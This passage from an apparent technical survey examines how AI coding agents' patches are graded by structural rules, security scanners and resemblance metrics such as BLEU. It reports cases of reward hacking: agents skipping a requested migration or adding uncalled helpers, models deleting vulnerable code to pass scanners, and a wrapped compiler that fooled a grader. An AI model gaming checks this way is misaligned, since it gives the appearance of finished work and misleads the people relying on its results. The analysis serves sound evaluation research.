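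False passes are as much of a concern. *RefactorPlatform* (Ben Amor, Mali and colleagues, 2026) uses the same tests as its only criterion for Python and reports pass rates of up to 89%. The paper says its checks make the pass rates reflect "behavior-preserving change", but nothing in the tests supports this for the Python tasks. Java patches must also compile and pass the project's tests.

### Rules that must distinguish old code from new

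CodeTaste has far more checks per task, and they were not written by hand. Its 100 tasks come from large refactorings in 87 open-source projects, and the reference patches change about 92 files on average. Each task has an average of 81 rules. About 18 are additive, describing code the refactoring should introduce, and about 63 are reductive, describing code it should remove.

In one task, for example, a project replaces a general helper function with several specialised ones. The reductive rule matches calls to the old helper, `useStoreSelector`. The additive rule matches calls of a certain shape to any function whose name starts with `use` and ends with `Store`. Two patches that call different functions, `useSettingStore` and `useSystemStore`, both satisfy the additive rule.

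An AI agent writes the rules from the task description and the old code, without seeing the reference patch. A program then runs each proposed rule on the project before and after the reference patch, and admits it only if the matches come out like this:

| | Before the reference patch | After the reference patch |
|---|---|---|
| Additive rule | No matches | At least one match |
| Reductive rule | At least one match | No matches |

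These conditions guarantee that an empty patch satisfies 0% of the rules and the reference patch 100%. They would also catch an easy mistake in writing rules for the weather program. A rule that looks for any `requests.get` call with a timeout matches `ping` in the old code, so the check would reject the rule, and the agent would have to narrow it to `fetch`. Anyone who writes structural rules can use this check, which needs only the two versions of the code.

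But the conditions do not test whether a rule accepts a correct patch written differently from the reference. An additive rule might insist on a class name that the original developer happened to pick, for example. Thillen and colleagues therefore had a language model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, remove additive rules that enforce an arbitrary choice, and asked a human expert to judge 30 of the rules independently:

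| | Model kept the rule | Model removed the rule |
|---|---|---|
| Expert found the rule reasonable | 14 | 1 |
| Expert found the rule arbitrary | 5 | 10 |

The model and the expert agreed on 24 of the 30 rules, or 80%. Random guessing would have matched the expert about half the time, since the expert put half of the rules in each group. In five of the six disagreements, the model kept a rule that the expert considered arbitrary. The model kept 19 rules in total, and if the same share held across the benchmark, about five of the 81 rules in an average task would penalise a patch for a harmless difference. The sample is small, so the true number could be quite different.

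In one of the benchmark's tasks, an unsuitable rule lowered a patch's score too much. The developers of Amazon's command-line tool had replaced an external testing library, `mock`, with the version built into Python. Claude Sonnet 4.5, working from a very short instruction, made the replacement in 144 of the 178 test files but satisfied only 15.6% of the rules. This was partly because it missed the other 34 files. It also lost points for importing the new library directly from Python, while the project's developers import it through a file of their own. Thillen and colleagues themselves call this penalty "a bit harsh". GPT-5.2 left all 178 files as they were and added a small module that made the old imports work, which satisfied 3.1% of the rules. The ranking of the two patches was still sensible, even though the higher score was too low.

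### Patches with the right form that fail the tests

CodeTaste also runs each project's tests, about 1,640 per task on average, so the structure of a patch can be compared with its behaviour. The results below are for tasks that describe the refactoring in detail. The last two columns are calculated from the paper's averages and do not appear in the paper.

| Agent's model | Rules satisfied, average per task | Tasks where the test suite passed | Rules satisfied where the suite passed | Rules satisfied where the suite failed |
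|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 89.0% | 76.0% | 92% | 81% |
| GPT-5.1 Codex Mini | 70.4% | 47.0% | 73% | 68% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 67.0% | 43.0% | 75% | 61% |
| MiniMax M2.7 | 62.8% | 49.0% | 62% | 63% |
| Qwen3 Coder | 36.4% | 30.0% | 36% | 37% |

Claude Sonnet 4.5's 67.0% is an average share of rules, and its 43.0% is a share of tasks, so the difference between them does not mean that 24% of its patches had the right form but did not work. Calculating that false-pass rate would require choosing a cutoff, such as 90% of the rules, and counting how many of the patches that failed the tests were above it. The published averages do not include that count.

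Thillen and colleagues also report an alignment score, which is the average share of rules satisfied when every patch that fails the tests counts as zero. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scores 32.1%. Only the 43% of tasks where the suite passed contribute to this score, so the average in those tasks was 32.1 / 0.43, or about 75%. Counting the rules that failing patches satisfied adds 34.9 points. These come from the other 57% of tasks, where the average was about 61%.

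The share of rules a patch satisfied was a weak sign of whether it would pass the tests. For three of the models, the patches that failed satisfied somewhat fewer rules than those that passed, and for MiniMax and Qwen3 there was no real difference. These are averages over fairly small groups (GPT-5.2 failed the tests on only 24 tasks), and the tasks differ in difficulty, so gaps of a few points mean little.

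The tests can also miss errors. Thillen and colleagues required only 30% of a project's tests to pass during setup, so in some projects a patch could break things that no working test covers.

A patch can satisfy almost every rule and still break the build, as happened in a task from Mockito, a Java testing library. The task was to divide one large package into five and rename several classes. Claude Sonnet 4.5 satisfied 99% of the rules, but it had used search-and-replace commands on every Java file in the test directory, and the project no longer built. GPT-5.2 edited the files individually and satisfied 100% of the rules, and the project built. A grader that read the code without building it would have rated the two patches almost equally.

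Additive rules are also easier to satisfy than reductive ones, because a single match anywhere in the project satisfies an additive rule, while a single leftover match breaks a reductive one. In a task from the database tool Bytebase, Claude Sonnet 4.5 changed 43 files, 8 fewer than the reference patch, and still scored 100%, which Thillen and colleagues describe as inflated. This difference between the rules may partly explain why all five models satisfied a larger share of the additive rules than of the reductive ones, although the gap for GPT-5.2 was less than one percentage point. Counting the matches, instead of only checking for one, would make additive rules harder to satisfy.

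Another benchmark, *SWE Refactor Bench* (Hong, Chi and colleagues, 2026), does publish counts of individual patches that pass a reading check and then fail the tests. Agents migrated entire projects to a different technology, for example from C to Rust. A language model first read the old and new code to check that the migration had really happened, and a test suite then compared the behaviour of the two versions. Of 520 attempts, 340 passed the reading check, and 252 of those (74%) failed the tests.

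Two features of the study limit how far its result applies to pattern checks. A model did the reading check by answering questions about each project, and it can take in more context than a fixed rule can. The tests were also extremely strict, averaging about 6,500 checks per task and allowing no errors. But even if passing 99% of those checks had been enough, 42% of the attempts that passed the reading check would have failed the tests.

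### When the task is about form

Hong and colleagues also found 30 attempts that preserved the program's behaviour by skipping the migration. No behavioural test can catch this, so a grader for migration tasks has to check the code's structure as well.

*Multi-Agent Coordinated Method-Level Refactoring of Rust Code* (2026) describes a smaller case, in which an agent must move part of a method into a helper function. The agent could add the helper but never call it, and leave the original method unchanged. The program would behave as before, but the agent would not have done the task.

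The rule still has to describe the right change. If a patch is supposed to move a function to another file without renaming it, a search for the function's name will find it whether or not the patch moved it. The grader has to check that the function is gone from the old file and present in the new one.

Ebrahimi and colleagues combine both kinds of evidence in 5,704 refactoring tasks that they generated to train a model. When the task is to rename a function, structural tests check that the new name has replaced the old one in the file that defines the function and in the code that refers to it. The project's existing tests must also keep passing. This precision limits the range of tasks, because the team included only changes that standard tools can make and their own checks can verify. Renames make up 96.4% of the tasks.

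A form check is fair only if the instruction states the form. CodeTaste also gives agents the same tasks with short descriptions, averaging 38 characters, such as "Refactor routing system". With these, GPT-5.2 satisfied an average of 10.6% of the rules, down from 89.0%, although its patches passed the tests more often, on 87% of tasks. In the routing task, which came from Bytebase, the original developers had renamed constants in the browser code. Claude Sonnet 4.5 reorganised the routing on the server instead and satisfied none of the rules. CodeTaste uses the short descriptions to measure how closely agents agree with human developers, and the rules suit that purpose, but a low score on these tasks does not mean that the agent's patch was bad.

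*Multi-step SWE* avoids this problem in its 13 migration tasks, which move old programs through successive versions of the software they depend on. The instruction lists the outdated constructs that the agent must remove. The grader examines the result with standard tools such as linters, which check source code against fixed rules. It also replays recordings of the original program's behaviour, so a patch that removes the old constructs but breaks the program will usually fail.

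The benchmark's developers also tried to cheat their own graders. In a task involving Protocol Buffers, a data format from Google, they passed a step with a small C program that unpacked and ran the official compiler. The output came from the real compiler, so comparing outputs could not expose the trick. They fixed this by searching for the official code in every file the agent can write, including inside compressed files.

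## Scanning a patch for insecure code

Most of the rules described so far look for code that a correct patch should contain. A security scanner looks for dangerous code instead, and a patch passes if no rule matches anything in the changed files. A pass may mean that the code is safe, but an empty file also passes, as does code with a flaw that no rule describes. Researchers have evaluated these scanners more often than other pattern checks, and the results range from close agreement with human reviewers to little better than chance.

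### The Insecure Code Detector

*Purple Llama CYBERSECEVAL* (Bhatt, Chennabasappa and colleagues, 2023) measured how often language models suggest insecure code. Its grader, the Insecure Code Detector, had about 189 patterns covering eight programming languages and 50 types of weakness from the Common Weakness Enumeration, a public catalogue. Some patterns were regular expressions. Others were rules for static analysers, which are programs that examine source code without running it. One of these analysers was Semgrep, whose rules look much like the code they match.

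Bhatt and colleagues also used the detector to create the tasks. They ran it over open-source code to find insecure lines, such as a call to `strcpy`, a C function that copies text without checking that it fits. They then gave a model the ten lines before the insecure one and asked it to continue the code, or had another model turn the surrounding code into a written instruction for it to follow. An answer passed if the detector found no insecure code in it.

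To check the detector, the team labelled 50 answers per language by hand and calculated two figures:

- **Precision** is the share of flagged programs that really are insecure.
- **Recall** is the share of insecure programs that the scanner flags.

The precision was 96% and the recall 79%, so 21% of the insecure answers were false passes. The rate of false fails can't be calculated from these two figures, because it also depends on how many secure programs there were. A scanner that flags 79 insecure programs and 3 secure ones has a precision of 96%, but it wrongly fails 0.3% of the secure programs if there were 1,000 of them and 30% if there were 10.

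Bhatt and colleagues considered this accurate enough to estimate a model's overall tendency to write insecure code across hundreds of tests, which requires less accuracy than deciding whether one patch is safe.

### How an insecure patch passes

The simplest false pass occurs when the rules don't cover a flaw. *Persistent Human Feedback, LLMs, and Static Analyzers for Secure Code Generation* (Firouzi and Ghafari, 2026) gives the example of a function that should redirect visitors only to example.com. It checks the address with a regular expression, but an address such as `https://example.com@evil.com` may get through. Browsers treat example.com as a user name here and go to evil.com. The scanners reported nothing. A rule that looks for redirects with no check would miss this flaw because the function does check the address, but incorrectly.

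Other flaws leave nothing to match. Suppose an agent adds an invoice page to the web shop:

```python
@app.get("/invoices/<int:number>")
@login_required
def show_invoice(number):
    invoice = load_invoice(number)
    return render_template("invoice.html", invoice=invoice)
```

Any customer who is logged in can read another customer's invoice by changing the number in the address. A secure version would add two lines before the `return`:

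```python
    if invoice.customer_id != current_user.id:
        abort(403)
```

Every line of the insecure version also appears in the secure one, so a rule that bans a construct can't flag the insecure version without also flagging the secure one. A rule that required an ownership check on every page would wrongly flag the product pages, which anyone may see. To judge both kinds of page correctly, the rule's author would have to specify which of the shop's pages are private.

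Some missing checks are easier to find because they belong with a particular call. For example, Bandit can report a `requests.get` call that has no timeout, because almost every such call should have one.

Rahman, Akil and colleagues (2026), in *SPLASH*, argue that missing checks are the main kind of flaw in generated code. They collected programs from 12 models for 899 tasks that had both functional and security tests. Of 38,774 programs that worked, 14,495 failed a security test. Four static analysers, including Bandit and Semgrep, reported a relevant problem in only 15% of these and in 12% of the secure programs, so a finding was little help in telling whether a program was safe.

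Because these false passes produce no report, someone has to look for them among the programs that passed. *Beyond Static Guarantees* (2026) describes a procedure in which a language model examines programs with no scanner findings and suggests weaknesses, which an automated system then tries to exploit in isolated containers.

### Passing by deleting the code

A program that does nothing would pass any security scan because it has no insecure lines. *A Comprehensive Study of LLM Secure Code Generation* (Dai, Xu and Tao, 2025) describes an example from its tests of methods meant to make models write safer code. The task was to create files containing random numbers. The model's original program passed all its unit tests, but it built file paths from unchecked input in three places. When a method called CodeGuard+ was applied, the model wrote only the imports and a function declaration, which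 would raise the method's score.

This failure happened repeatedly. The same model, DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Lite, had written 146 programs that worked but contained a flaw the scanners could detect. Each of the four methods turned between 20 and 69 of these into programs that passed the scanners but no longer worked. Dai and colleagues inspected all 183 such results and found that in about 143 of them, the method had simply removed the vulnerable code.

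Their results for GPT-3.5 Turbo show how this affects a score. They applied PromSec, a method that revises the prompt until Bandit finds no problems. The share of programs that Bandit passed rose from 75% to 85%, while the share that passed all their unit tests fell from 51% to 32%. The share that passed the unit tests and three scanners, the measure closest to what a user wants, fell from 32% to 24%.

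The same problem may have affected CyberSecEval's comparison of models, where models that were better at programming tended to write more insecure code. Bhatt and colleagues speculated that better models also learn more insecure practices from their training data. Another possible reason is that weak models produced more unusable code, which contained less to flag. The team did record how closely each answer resembled the original code, because they recognised that unusable answers could score well on security.

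Attacking the running program does not solve this problem by itself, because an attack also fails when the program doesn't work. *Static Analysis Guidance for Secure LLM Code Generation* (Lunghi, Djire and colleagues, 2026) reports an example from BaxBench, a benchmark of web servers. The tasks require each server to accept connections from outside its container, but a Semgrep rule flags the setting that allows this. Models that were given the warning removed the setting in 79 of 83 cases, although the prompt told them to put the task first. For one model, the share of servers that an attack broke into fell from 32% to 22%, while the share that worked fell from 66% to 48%. A grader that uses this rule also wrongly rejects servers that follow their instructions.

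A security check therefore needs to be paired with a check that the program still works. *Secure Code Generation via Online Reinforcement Learning with Vulnerability Reward Model* (2026) describes a training reward that compares the length and syntax tree of each answer with those of the answer the model gave before training. This catches the empty file but, like Aider's node count, can miss a broken program of the right size and shape. Functional tests, where they exist, are a more direct check.

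### The measurements side by side

The studies in the table below compared scanner findings with other evidence of whether the code was secure. Three of them use CodeQL, which loads source code into a database and can trace values between functions. Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used it in *Understanding and Improving Model Editing for Secure Code Generation* to grade the output of models they had altered to write more secure code. *A.S.E 2.0* (2026) compares static analysis with working exploits on programs written for existing repositories.

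| Study | Programs, and how the researchers judged them | Scanner | Insecure | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bhatt and colleagues | 50 per language, by hand | Insecure Code Detector | Not given | 96% | 79% |
| Sun and colleagues | 40, by hand | CodeQL | 53% | 95% | 90.5% |
| Firouzi and Ghafari | 1,080, by hand | CodeQL | 39% | 67% | 34% |
| Firouzi and Ghafari | The same 1,080 | Semgrep | 39% | 52% | 54% |
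| Dai and colleagues | 42, by hand | CodeQL | 50% | 100% | 10% |
| *A.S.E 2.0* | 28,984, by exploits | Static analysis | About 75% | 87% | 60% |
| Rahman and colleagues | 38,774, by security tests | Four analysers | 37% | About 43% | 15% |
| Lunghi and colleagues, RiskyPy | 211, by a language model | Semgrep and Bandit | 45.5% | 47.6% | 93.8% |
| Lunghi and colleagues, BaxBench | 166, by exploits | Semgrep and Bandit | 41.0% | 38.6% | 32.4% |
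| Lunghi and colleagues, SecEvalPlus | 347, by security tests | Semgrep and Bandit | 62.0% | 75.0% | 4.2% |

The two figures marked "about" and the percentages for Dai and colleagues are calculated from other numbers in the papers. The last three rows cover programs written by DeepSeek-V4.1-flash, the strongest of the three models in that study.

The "Insecure" column gives the base rate, and precision means little without it, because a scanner that flagged programs at random would have a precision about equal to the base rate. The 87% in *A.S.E 2.0* is much higher than the 52% for Semgrep, but about 75% of the programs in *A.S.E 2.0* were insecure. Each figure is 12 or 13 points above its base rate.

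Recall can be misleading in a similar way. On RiskyPy, the scanners flagged 189 of the 211 working programs (90%), including 99 of the 115 judged secure. Their recall was 93.8%, but flagging that many programs at random would have caught about 90% of the insecure ones. For the other two models, recall on RiskyPy was 80.0% and 81.0%, and precision was again only about three points above the base rate.

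### Why the results differ so much

The choice of tasks partly explains the difference in recall. RiskyPy kept a task only if Bandit or Semgrep had flagged a model's solution to it, so high recall was almost guaranteed. Many of the common weaknesses that SecEvalPlus targets have no telltale syntax, and the scanners caught only 4.2% to 5.6% of its insecure programs, depending on the model. The 75% precision in the table is based on just 12 flagged programs, nine of which were insecure.

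The same two scanners, run on code by the same model, had recalls of 94%, 32% and 4% on three sets of tasks. A published recall is a poor guide to a scanner's performance unless it was measured on tasks like the ones the scanner will grade. The Insecure Code Detector had an advantage similar to the one on RiskyPy, because its own findings determined the prompts.

Testing a scanner on known vulnerabilities can also overstate how well it will work on code written by models. When *A.S.E 2.0* tested its static analysis rules on code with known verdicts, they missed 17% of the vulnerable versions. On the models' code, they missed 40% of the programs that an exploit broke.

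The choice of rules matters as much. CodeQL's recall ranges from 10% to 90.5% in the table, but the studies used it differently. Sun and colleagues used 41 rules matched to the weaknesses their tasks were designed to provoke. Twelve had been written for those scenarios, and researchers had already checked the set by hand and had two errors corrected. Dai and colleagues blame CodeQL's misses on its rules, which don't cover every weakness in the catalogue. The 10% comes from a benchmark designed to test security. On a set of answers to 1,140 general programming tasks, CodeQL rated 98.8% secure, while Bandit rated 74.8% secure and a third scanner, Bearer, 65.4%. Bearer reported one weakness, the use of broken or risky cryptography, 200 times.

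Adding a second scanner may not help much, because scanners often miss the same flaws. In Firouzi and Ghafari's study, CodeQL caught 34% of the vulnerable programs and Semgrep caught 54%, while 30% were caught by both. A grader that failed every program flagged by either scanner would therefore have caught 58%, only four points more than Semgrep alone.

 

The studies also disagree about what counts as insecure. The Insecure Code Detector looks for risky practices, whether or not an attacker could exploit them. A risky practice is easier to establish from a few lines of code than an exploitable flaw. A successful exploit proves that a program is vulnerable, but a program that resists one exploit may still be vulnerable to another. In *A.S.E 2.0*, variants of the original exploits broke 7.3% of the programs that had resisted the first versions. Some of the scanner's apparent false alarms may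 therefore have been real flaws.

How well human reviewers agree depends on the question they are asked. Firouzi and Ghafari's reviewers looked for one named weakness in each program and agreed almost perfectly, with a kappa of 0.94 (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance). Lunghi and colleagues asked two experienced engineers whether RiskyPy programs were secure in general, and the engineers agreed on only 33 of 50, with a kappa of 0.36. The language model that supplied the RiskyPy verdicts agreed with each engineer slightly more often than the engineers agreed with each other. Because the engineers agreed so little, this is weak evidence that the model's verdicts are right, and the precision figures for RiskyPy are therefore uncertain.

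Even an apparently clear example of insecure code can be debatable. Dai and colleagues show a program that CodeQL passed even though it runs a user-supplied shell script without checking for malicious commands. But the instruction was to run the provided script, so whether this is a vulnerability depends on who is allowed to provide it, which isn't specified in the code.

The result from Sun and colleagues depends on how they chose their sample. CodeQL agreed with manual inspection on 37 of 40 programs. It wrongly warned of a buffer overflow in one program, which was writing a short number into a 100-character buffer. It missed flaws in the other two, one of which was a C program that requested memory and used it without checking that the request had succeeded.

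The 40 programs were split evenly between ones that CodeQL had flagged and ones it had passed. In the main experiment, however, CodeQL passed about 70% of the unaltered models' programs. If it also missed flaws in 2 of every 20 programs it passed there, its recall would be about 80% instead of 90.5%. That is still a good result, but the estimate is based on only two missed flaws.

### Totals and rankings

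A scanner's overall pass rate can be accurate even when it misjudges many individual programs. Firouzi and Ghafari's reviewers found 61% of the programs secure, and Semgrep passed 60%. But Semgrep passed roughly 200 vulnerable programs and failed roughly 200 secure ones, and these errors happened to cancel out. They might not cancel out with different tasks or another model.

Scanner scores may also rank methods incorrectly. *A.S.E 2.0* compares several ways of giving a model information about the surrounding repository. The methods' rankings under static analysis agreed only moderately with their rankings under exploits. The paper concludes that scanning alone would have favoured methods whose code "merely contains defensive patterns".

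The problem gets worse if the model receives the scanner's warnings while it works. Lunghi and colleagues tested four ways of giving models these warnings, with three models on RiskyPy. In all 12 combinations, the share of working programs with no findings rose significantly, by 12 to 48 percentage points. According to the language-model judge, the share of working, secure programs rose significantly in only two. Anyone who gives an agent a scanner should therefore grade its patches another way.

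Scanner developers seldom report the figures needed to predict such errors. *Many Tools, Few Exploitable Vulnerabilities* (2026), a survey of 246 security analysers, found that 182 papers showed that a tool could detect vulnerabilities, but only 43 reported precision and 39 recall.

### Scanning agents' patches

Most of these studies scanned newly written programs. For a patch to an existing project, a grader should scan each file before and after the patch and count only new findings.

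Vulnerabilities are also likely to be rarer in ordinary bug fixes than in tasks designed to provoke them, which lowers the scanner's precision. Suppose 20 of 1,000 patches are insecure, and a scanner catches 16 of them but also flags 5% of the 980 safe ones. It will flag 65 patches, of which 49 are safe.

*How Safe Are AI-Generated Patches?* (2025) reports a similar pattern for agents working on SWE-bench. Bandit, Semgrep and CodeQL produced 1,057 findings for patches by one agent, SWE-agent. A majority vote reduced these to 54, and manual inspection confirmed four. For another agent, OpenHands, inspection confirmed 44 of 195. The researchers inspected only flagged patches, so these numbers don't measure how many flaws the scanners missed.

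Most of the flagged patches were safe, so a grader that failed every flagged patch would usually have been wrong. The scan was still useful for choosing which patches a person should read. For example, Bandit and Semgrep both flagged a patch that resolved the reported issue but allowed SQL injection, in which an attacker's input runs as a database command.

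## Scoring a patch by its resemblance to the reference patch

Someone has to write down what text patterns, syntax rules and security scanners should look for. A resemblance score needs only a reference patch, and any merged fix in a public repository can serve as one. But most tasks have several correct answers, and the score measures a patch's distance from only one of them.

### Four measures applied to two patches

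Suppose the web shop shows customers their past orders, oldest first:

```python
QUERY = """
SELECT * FROM orders
WHERE customer = ?
ORDER BY id
"""

def list_orders(db, customer):
    rows = db.execute(QUERY, [customer]).fetchall()
    return rows
```

The task is to show the newest order first. The reference patch adds the line `rows = rows[::-1]` before the `return`, which reverses the list. One agent adds `rows = rows[::1]`, which copies the list without reversing it and fixes nothing. Another changes the last line of the query to `ORDER BY id DESC`, so the database returns the newest order first. The calculations below compare only the added lines, to keep the arithmetic short.

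**Exact match** gives 1 if the two texts are identical and 0 otherwise. Both agents get 0. A patch that scores 1 is as correct as the reference patch, because the same change to the same code behaves the same way. A score of 0 gives almost no information about whether the patch works.

**Sequence similarity** scores two texts by the stretches of characters they share. Python's `difflib.SequenceMatcher` finds the longest run of characters that occurs in both texts, then repeats the search to the left and right of that run. If the runs contain M characters in total and the two texts contain T, the score is 2M / T. The wrong line shares the runs `rows = rows[::` and `1]` with the reference, a total of 16 characters, and scores 2 × 16 / (17 + 16) = 0.97. The correct line shares only two spaces and scores 2 × 2 / (17 + 16) = 0.12.

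BLEU comes from machine translation and counts overlapping sequences of words, or in code, tokens. For each length from one to four tokens, it calculates the share of the candidate's sequences that also occur in the reference. These shares are called p₁ to p₄, and the score is

BLEU = BP × (p₁ × p₂ × p₃ × p₄)^(1/4)

BP is a penalty for candidates shorter than the reference. The wrong line has eight tokens and the reference has nine. The four shares are 8/8, 6/7, 4/6 and 3/5, and the penalty is e^(1 − 9/8) = 0.88, so the score is 0.68. The correct line has no token in common with the reference, so it scores 0.

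The last measure, **subtree overlap**, parses both texts and calculates the share of the reference's subtrees that also occur in the candidate. If operators don't count separately, the reference line has six distinct subtrees: the whole assignment, the name `rows`, the indexing expression, the slice, `-1` and `1`. The wrong line contains two of them, the name and the `1`. The correct line is part of a string and contains none.

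| | `rows = rows[::1]` | `ORDER BY id DESC` |
|---|---|---|
| Newest order first? | No | Yes |
| Exact match | 0 | 0 |
| Sequence similarity | 0.97 | 0.12 |
| BLEU | 0.68 | 0 |
| Subtree overlap | 0.33 | 0 |

On the last three measures, any cutoff low enough to pass the correct patch also passes the wrong one. The wrong patch scores lowest on subtree overlap because a change deep in the tree alters every subtree that contains it.

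Real graders compare larger texts, which can distort the score in two ways. If the grader compares whole files instead of diffs, an agent that changes nothing gets a near-perfect score. For example, if the reference adds 20 characters to a 10,000-character file, the untouched file scores 20,000 / 20,020, or 0.999. The score can also come out too low, because if the second text has at least 200 characters, `SequenceMatcher` by default ignores very common characters when looking for the start of a match. In a diff, that includes most letters. Setting `autojunk=False` turns off this filtering.

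### Early evidence against BLEU

Researchers commonly used BLEU to compare code-writing models until about 2021. *CodeBLEU* (2020) added syntax-tree and data-flow comparisons to it and measured how well the resulting metric correlated with human ratings. Plain BLEU's correlation with those ratings was already 0.92 to 0.97, depending on the task. But these correlations compare scores for whole systems, so they don't show whether BLEU can distinguish a working program from a broken one.

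*Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (2021), which introduced the HumanEval benchmark, compared the BLEU scores of programs equivalent to the reference solution with those of programs known to produce a different result on some input. The non-equivalent programs often scored higher. In an example from a Princeton University lecture, a program equivalent to the reference scores 66 out of 100, while a non-equivalent one scores 81. HumanEval grades by running unit tests instead, and most later benchmarks did the same.

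### SWE-RL: resemblance as a training reward

Resemblance scores became popular again as a way to train models. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task several times, a reward function scores the attempts, and training makes the better-scoring ones more likely. Using resemblance as the reward avoids setting up an environment for every task.

Meta's *SWE-RL* was the first large test of this idea on real repositories. The researchers collected about 11 million pull requests, excluding every project in SWE-bench, and selected bug fixes with a linked issue as training tasks. The model, Llama 3.3 70B, received the issue and the full text of the relevant files, and wrote its edits in a fixed format. The reward was −1 for a badly formatted answer and otherwise equaled the answer's sequence similarity to the merged patch. In each of 1,600 training steps, the model made 16 attempts at each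 of 32 problems, and the training method compared each attempt's reward with those of the other 15 attempts at the same problem.

The table shows how well the models repaired code in SWE-bench Verified when they were told which files to change:

| Model | Answers in the correct format | Tasks solved |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3, one answer | 12.2% | 5.4% |
| Llama 3.3, vote among 20 answers | 44.6% | 16.6% |
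| Llama 3.3 after fine-tuning on worked examples | 96.2% | 29.6% |
| Llama 3.3 after training with the similarity reward | 95.6% | 34.8% |

Much of the improvement over the original model probably came from formatting. With one answer per task, the original model got the format right on 12.2% of tasks and solved 5.4%. It therefore solved about 44% of the tasks it formatted correctly, although those may have been easier. The fine-tuned model is a better comparison because it formatted its answers as well as the similarity-trained model did and learned from the same pool of pull requests. The similarity-trained model solved 5.2 percentage points more tasks than the fine-tuned model.

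The paper's headline result is higher, at 41.0%, but it came from having the model trained using text similarity generate 500 patches per task, then running tests to help choose one.

The researchers also trained a version that earned 1 for an exact match and 0 for any other well-formatted answer. It learned the format about as well but repaired less code, and its average reward was still close to zero at the end of training. This happened because when none of the 16 attempts matches the merged patch exactly, all the well-formatted ones earn the same reward, and the model learns only to avoid the −1. Sequence similarity still ranks those attempts, so the model can learn from the differences between them.

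The ranking can be wrong. If the two patches for the order list were in the same group, training would favour `rows[::1]` over the working query. *SWE-RL* acknowledges that its reward may discourage the model from exploring correct solutions that differ from the reference. Training can still work despite such mistakes if, over thousands of groups, patches that edit the right lines in roughly the right way tend to score higher than patches that don't. But when a grader judges a single patch, there are no other results to average out an error.

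### Comparing the text or asking a model

Wang, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Nemotron-Cascade*, tested whether a better measure of resemblance produces a better model. They showed the agent's patch and the reference patch to another model, Kimi-Dev-72B, and asked whether the two were semantically similar. The reward was the probability that Kimi-Dev-72B assigned to "yes", rather than a text similarity score. A patch that could not be parsed received −1, and one that left the code unchanged received 0.

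They trained the same 14-billion-parameter model with each reward. For both, they also tried a variant that replaced every score below 0.5 with 0. The results are the average percentage of SWE-bench Verified tasks solved over four runs:

| Reward | Model is given the right files | Model is given four files found by search |
|---|---|---|
| Before this training | 41.7% | 38.8% |
| Text similarity | 42.6% | 41.2% |
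| Text similarity, scores below 0.5 set to 0 | 42.8% | 41.6% |
| Model's judgement | 43.0% | 42.3% |
| Model's judgement, scores below 0.5 set to 0 | 42.9% | 42.1% |

Every reward helped, and most of the gain in the second column came with plain text similarity. Wang and colleagues conclude from the third row that text similarity below 0.5 is an unreliable guide. That is plausible, since a hopeless patch and a correct one written differently, like the changed query, can both score low. But the evidence is thin. On 500 tasks, the improvements of 0.2 and 0.4 points amount to one and two extra solutions per run. The share of tasks solved in at least one of four runs rose slightly more, by 1.0 and 1.2 points. The model's judgement beat unmodified text similarity by 0.4 and 1.1 points, which are also small differences.

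The cutoff of 0.5 was a setting for training. It does not mean that a patch scoring above 0.5 is likely to be correct.

### A reward that does not count added code

Some rewards combine several measures in the hope that one will catch what another misses. *SeCuRepair* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) trained a model to repair vulnerable C and C++ functions. Most vulnerabilities in its data came without a working build or tests, so it rewarded resemblance to the human fix. Code that failed to parse earned 0. Otherwise, the reward was the average of four scores: BLEU, subtree overlap, overlap in data flow (how values pass between variables) and similarity of control flow (the order in which statements can run).

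The subtree score is

Sim(ŷ, y) = |S(ŷ) ∩ S(y)| / |S(y)|

where y is the reference, ŷ is the model's version, and S is the set of subtrees in each. The denominator counts only the reference's subtrees. Suppose the reference has 40. A candidate that contains all 40 and nothing else scores 40/40, and so does a candidate that contains all 40 and 60 others. If the formula divided by the number of distinct subtrees in either version, the second candidate would score 40/100.

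The 60 extra subtrees could include a second, unchecked copy of the dangerous operation. Inserting a statement changes the subtrees that enclose it, such as the function body, so the candidate may lose a few points. But adding more statements in the same place does not lower the score further.

The same property is a problem when a fix only deletes code. If the human fix removes one dangerous call from a function, the unrepaired function still contains nearly all the subtrees of the repaired one, so it gets a high subtree score. The data-flow score has the same weakness because it also divides by the reference alone. BLEU and the control-flow score can fall when a candidate contains extra code, which reduces the error in the average but doesn't eliminate it.

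The published results don't show whether this happened, because Yang and colleagues did not run the repaired programs. On CodeBLEU, their main automatic measure, the trained model scored 36.1% on one of their two datasets, compared with 26.3% for the best earlier system. CodeBLEU rewards overlap in tokens, syntax and data flow, so a model trained on those quantities should improve on it. Four experts also rated 309 repairs and considered 58% of them workable drafts, compared with 50% for GPT-4o. But they rated similarity to the human fix, so their ratings are not independent evidence that the vulnerabilities were gone.

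### Five rewards compared by running tests

Ouyang, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *A Study of Reinforcement Learning Reward for Code Generation*, did measure the effect with tests. They trained four models of 7 to 8 billion parameters on 1,438 hard programming problems, using one reward at a time:

- format, whether a program could be extracted from the answer;
- syntax, whether the program parsed;
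- static checking, the score that the code checker Pylint gave it;
- similarity to a reference solution, with a weight of 0.3 on shared tokens and 0.7 on counts of syntax-tree features;
- execution, the share of tests passed.

Each trained model then took five test-based benchmarks, which gives 20 comparisons with the untrained models for each reward. The counts below come from the published scores:

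| Reward | Better than untrained | Equal | Worse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Static checking | 15 | 0 | 5 |
| Execution | 12 | 1 | 7 |
| Similarity | 9 | 1 | 10 |
| Format | 6 | 3 | 11 |
| Syntax | 6 | 1 | 13 |

The similarity reward harmed models about as often as it helped them. With it, DiffuCoder improved from 65.2% to 68.9% on HumanEval but fell from 13.4% to 7.1% on LiveCodeBench, which uses newer problems. Even the execution reward made models worse in 7 of 20 comparisons. Many of the other differences are only a point or two, and each comes from a single training run, so the ranking of the rewards is less certain than the table suggests.

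A difference in tasks may explain why this result seems to conflict with the gains in *SWE-RL* and *Nemotron-Cascade*. Ouyang and colleagues used short, self-contained problems, where a model writes the whole program and can choose any algorithm. A patch to an existing project has to fit the code around it, which may leave fewer ways to write it and make resemblance more informative. This explanation is a guess, because the models and amounts of training also differed.

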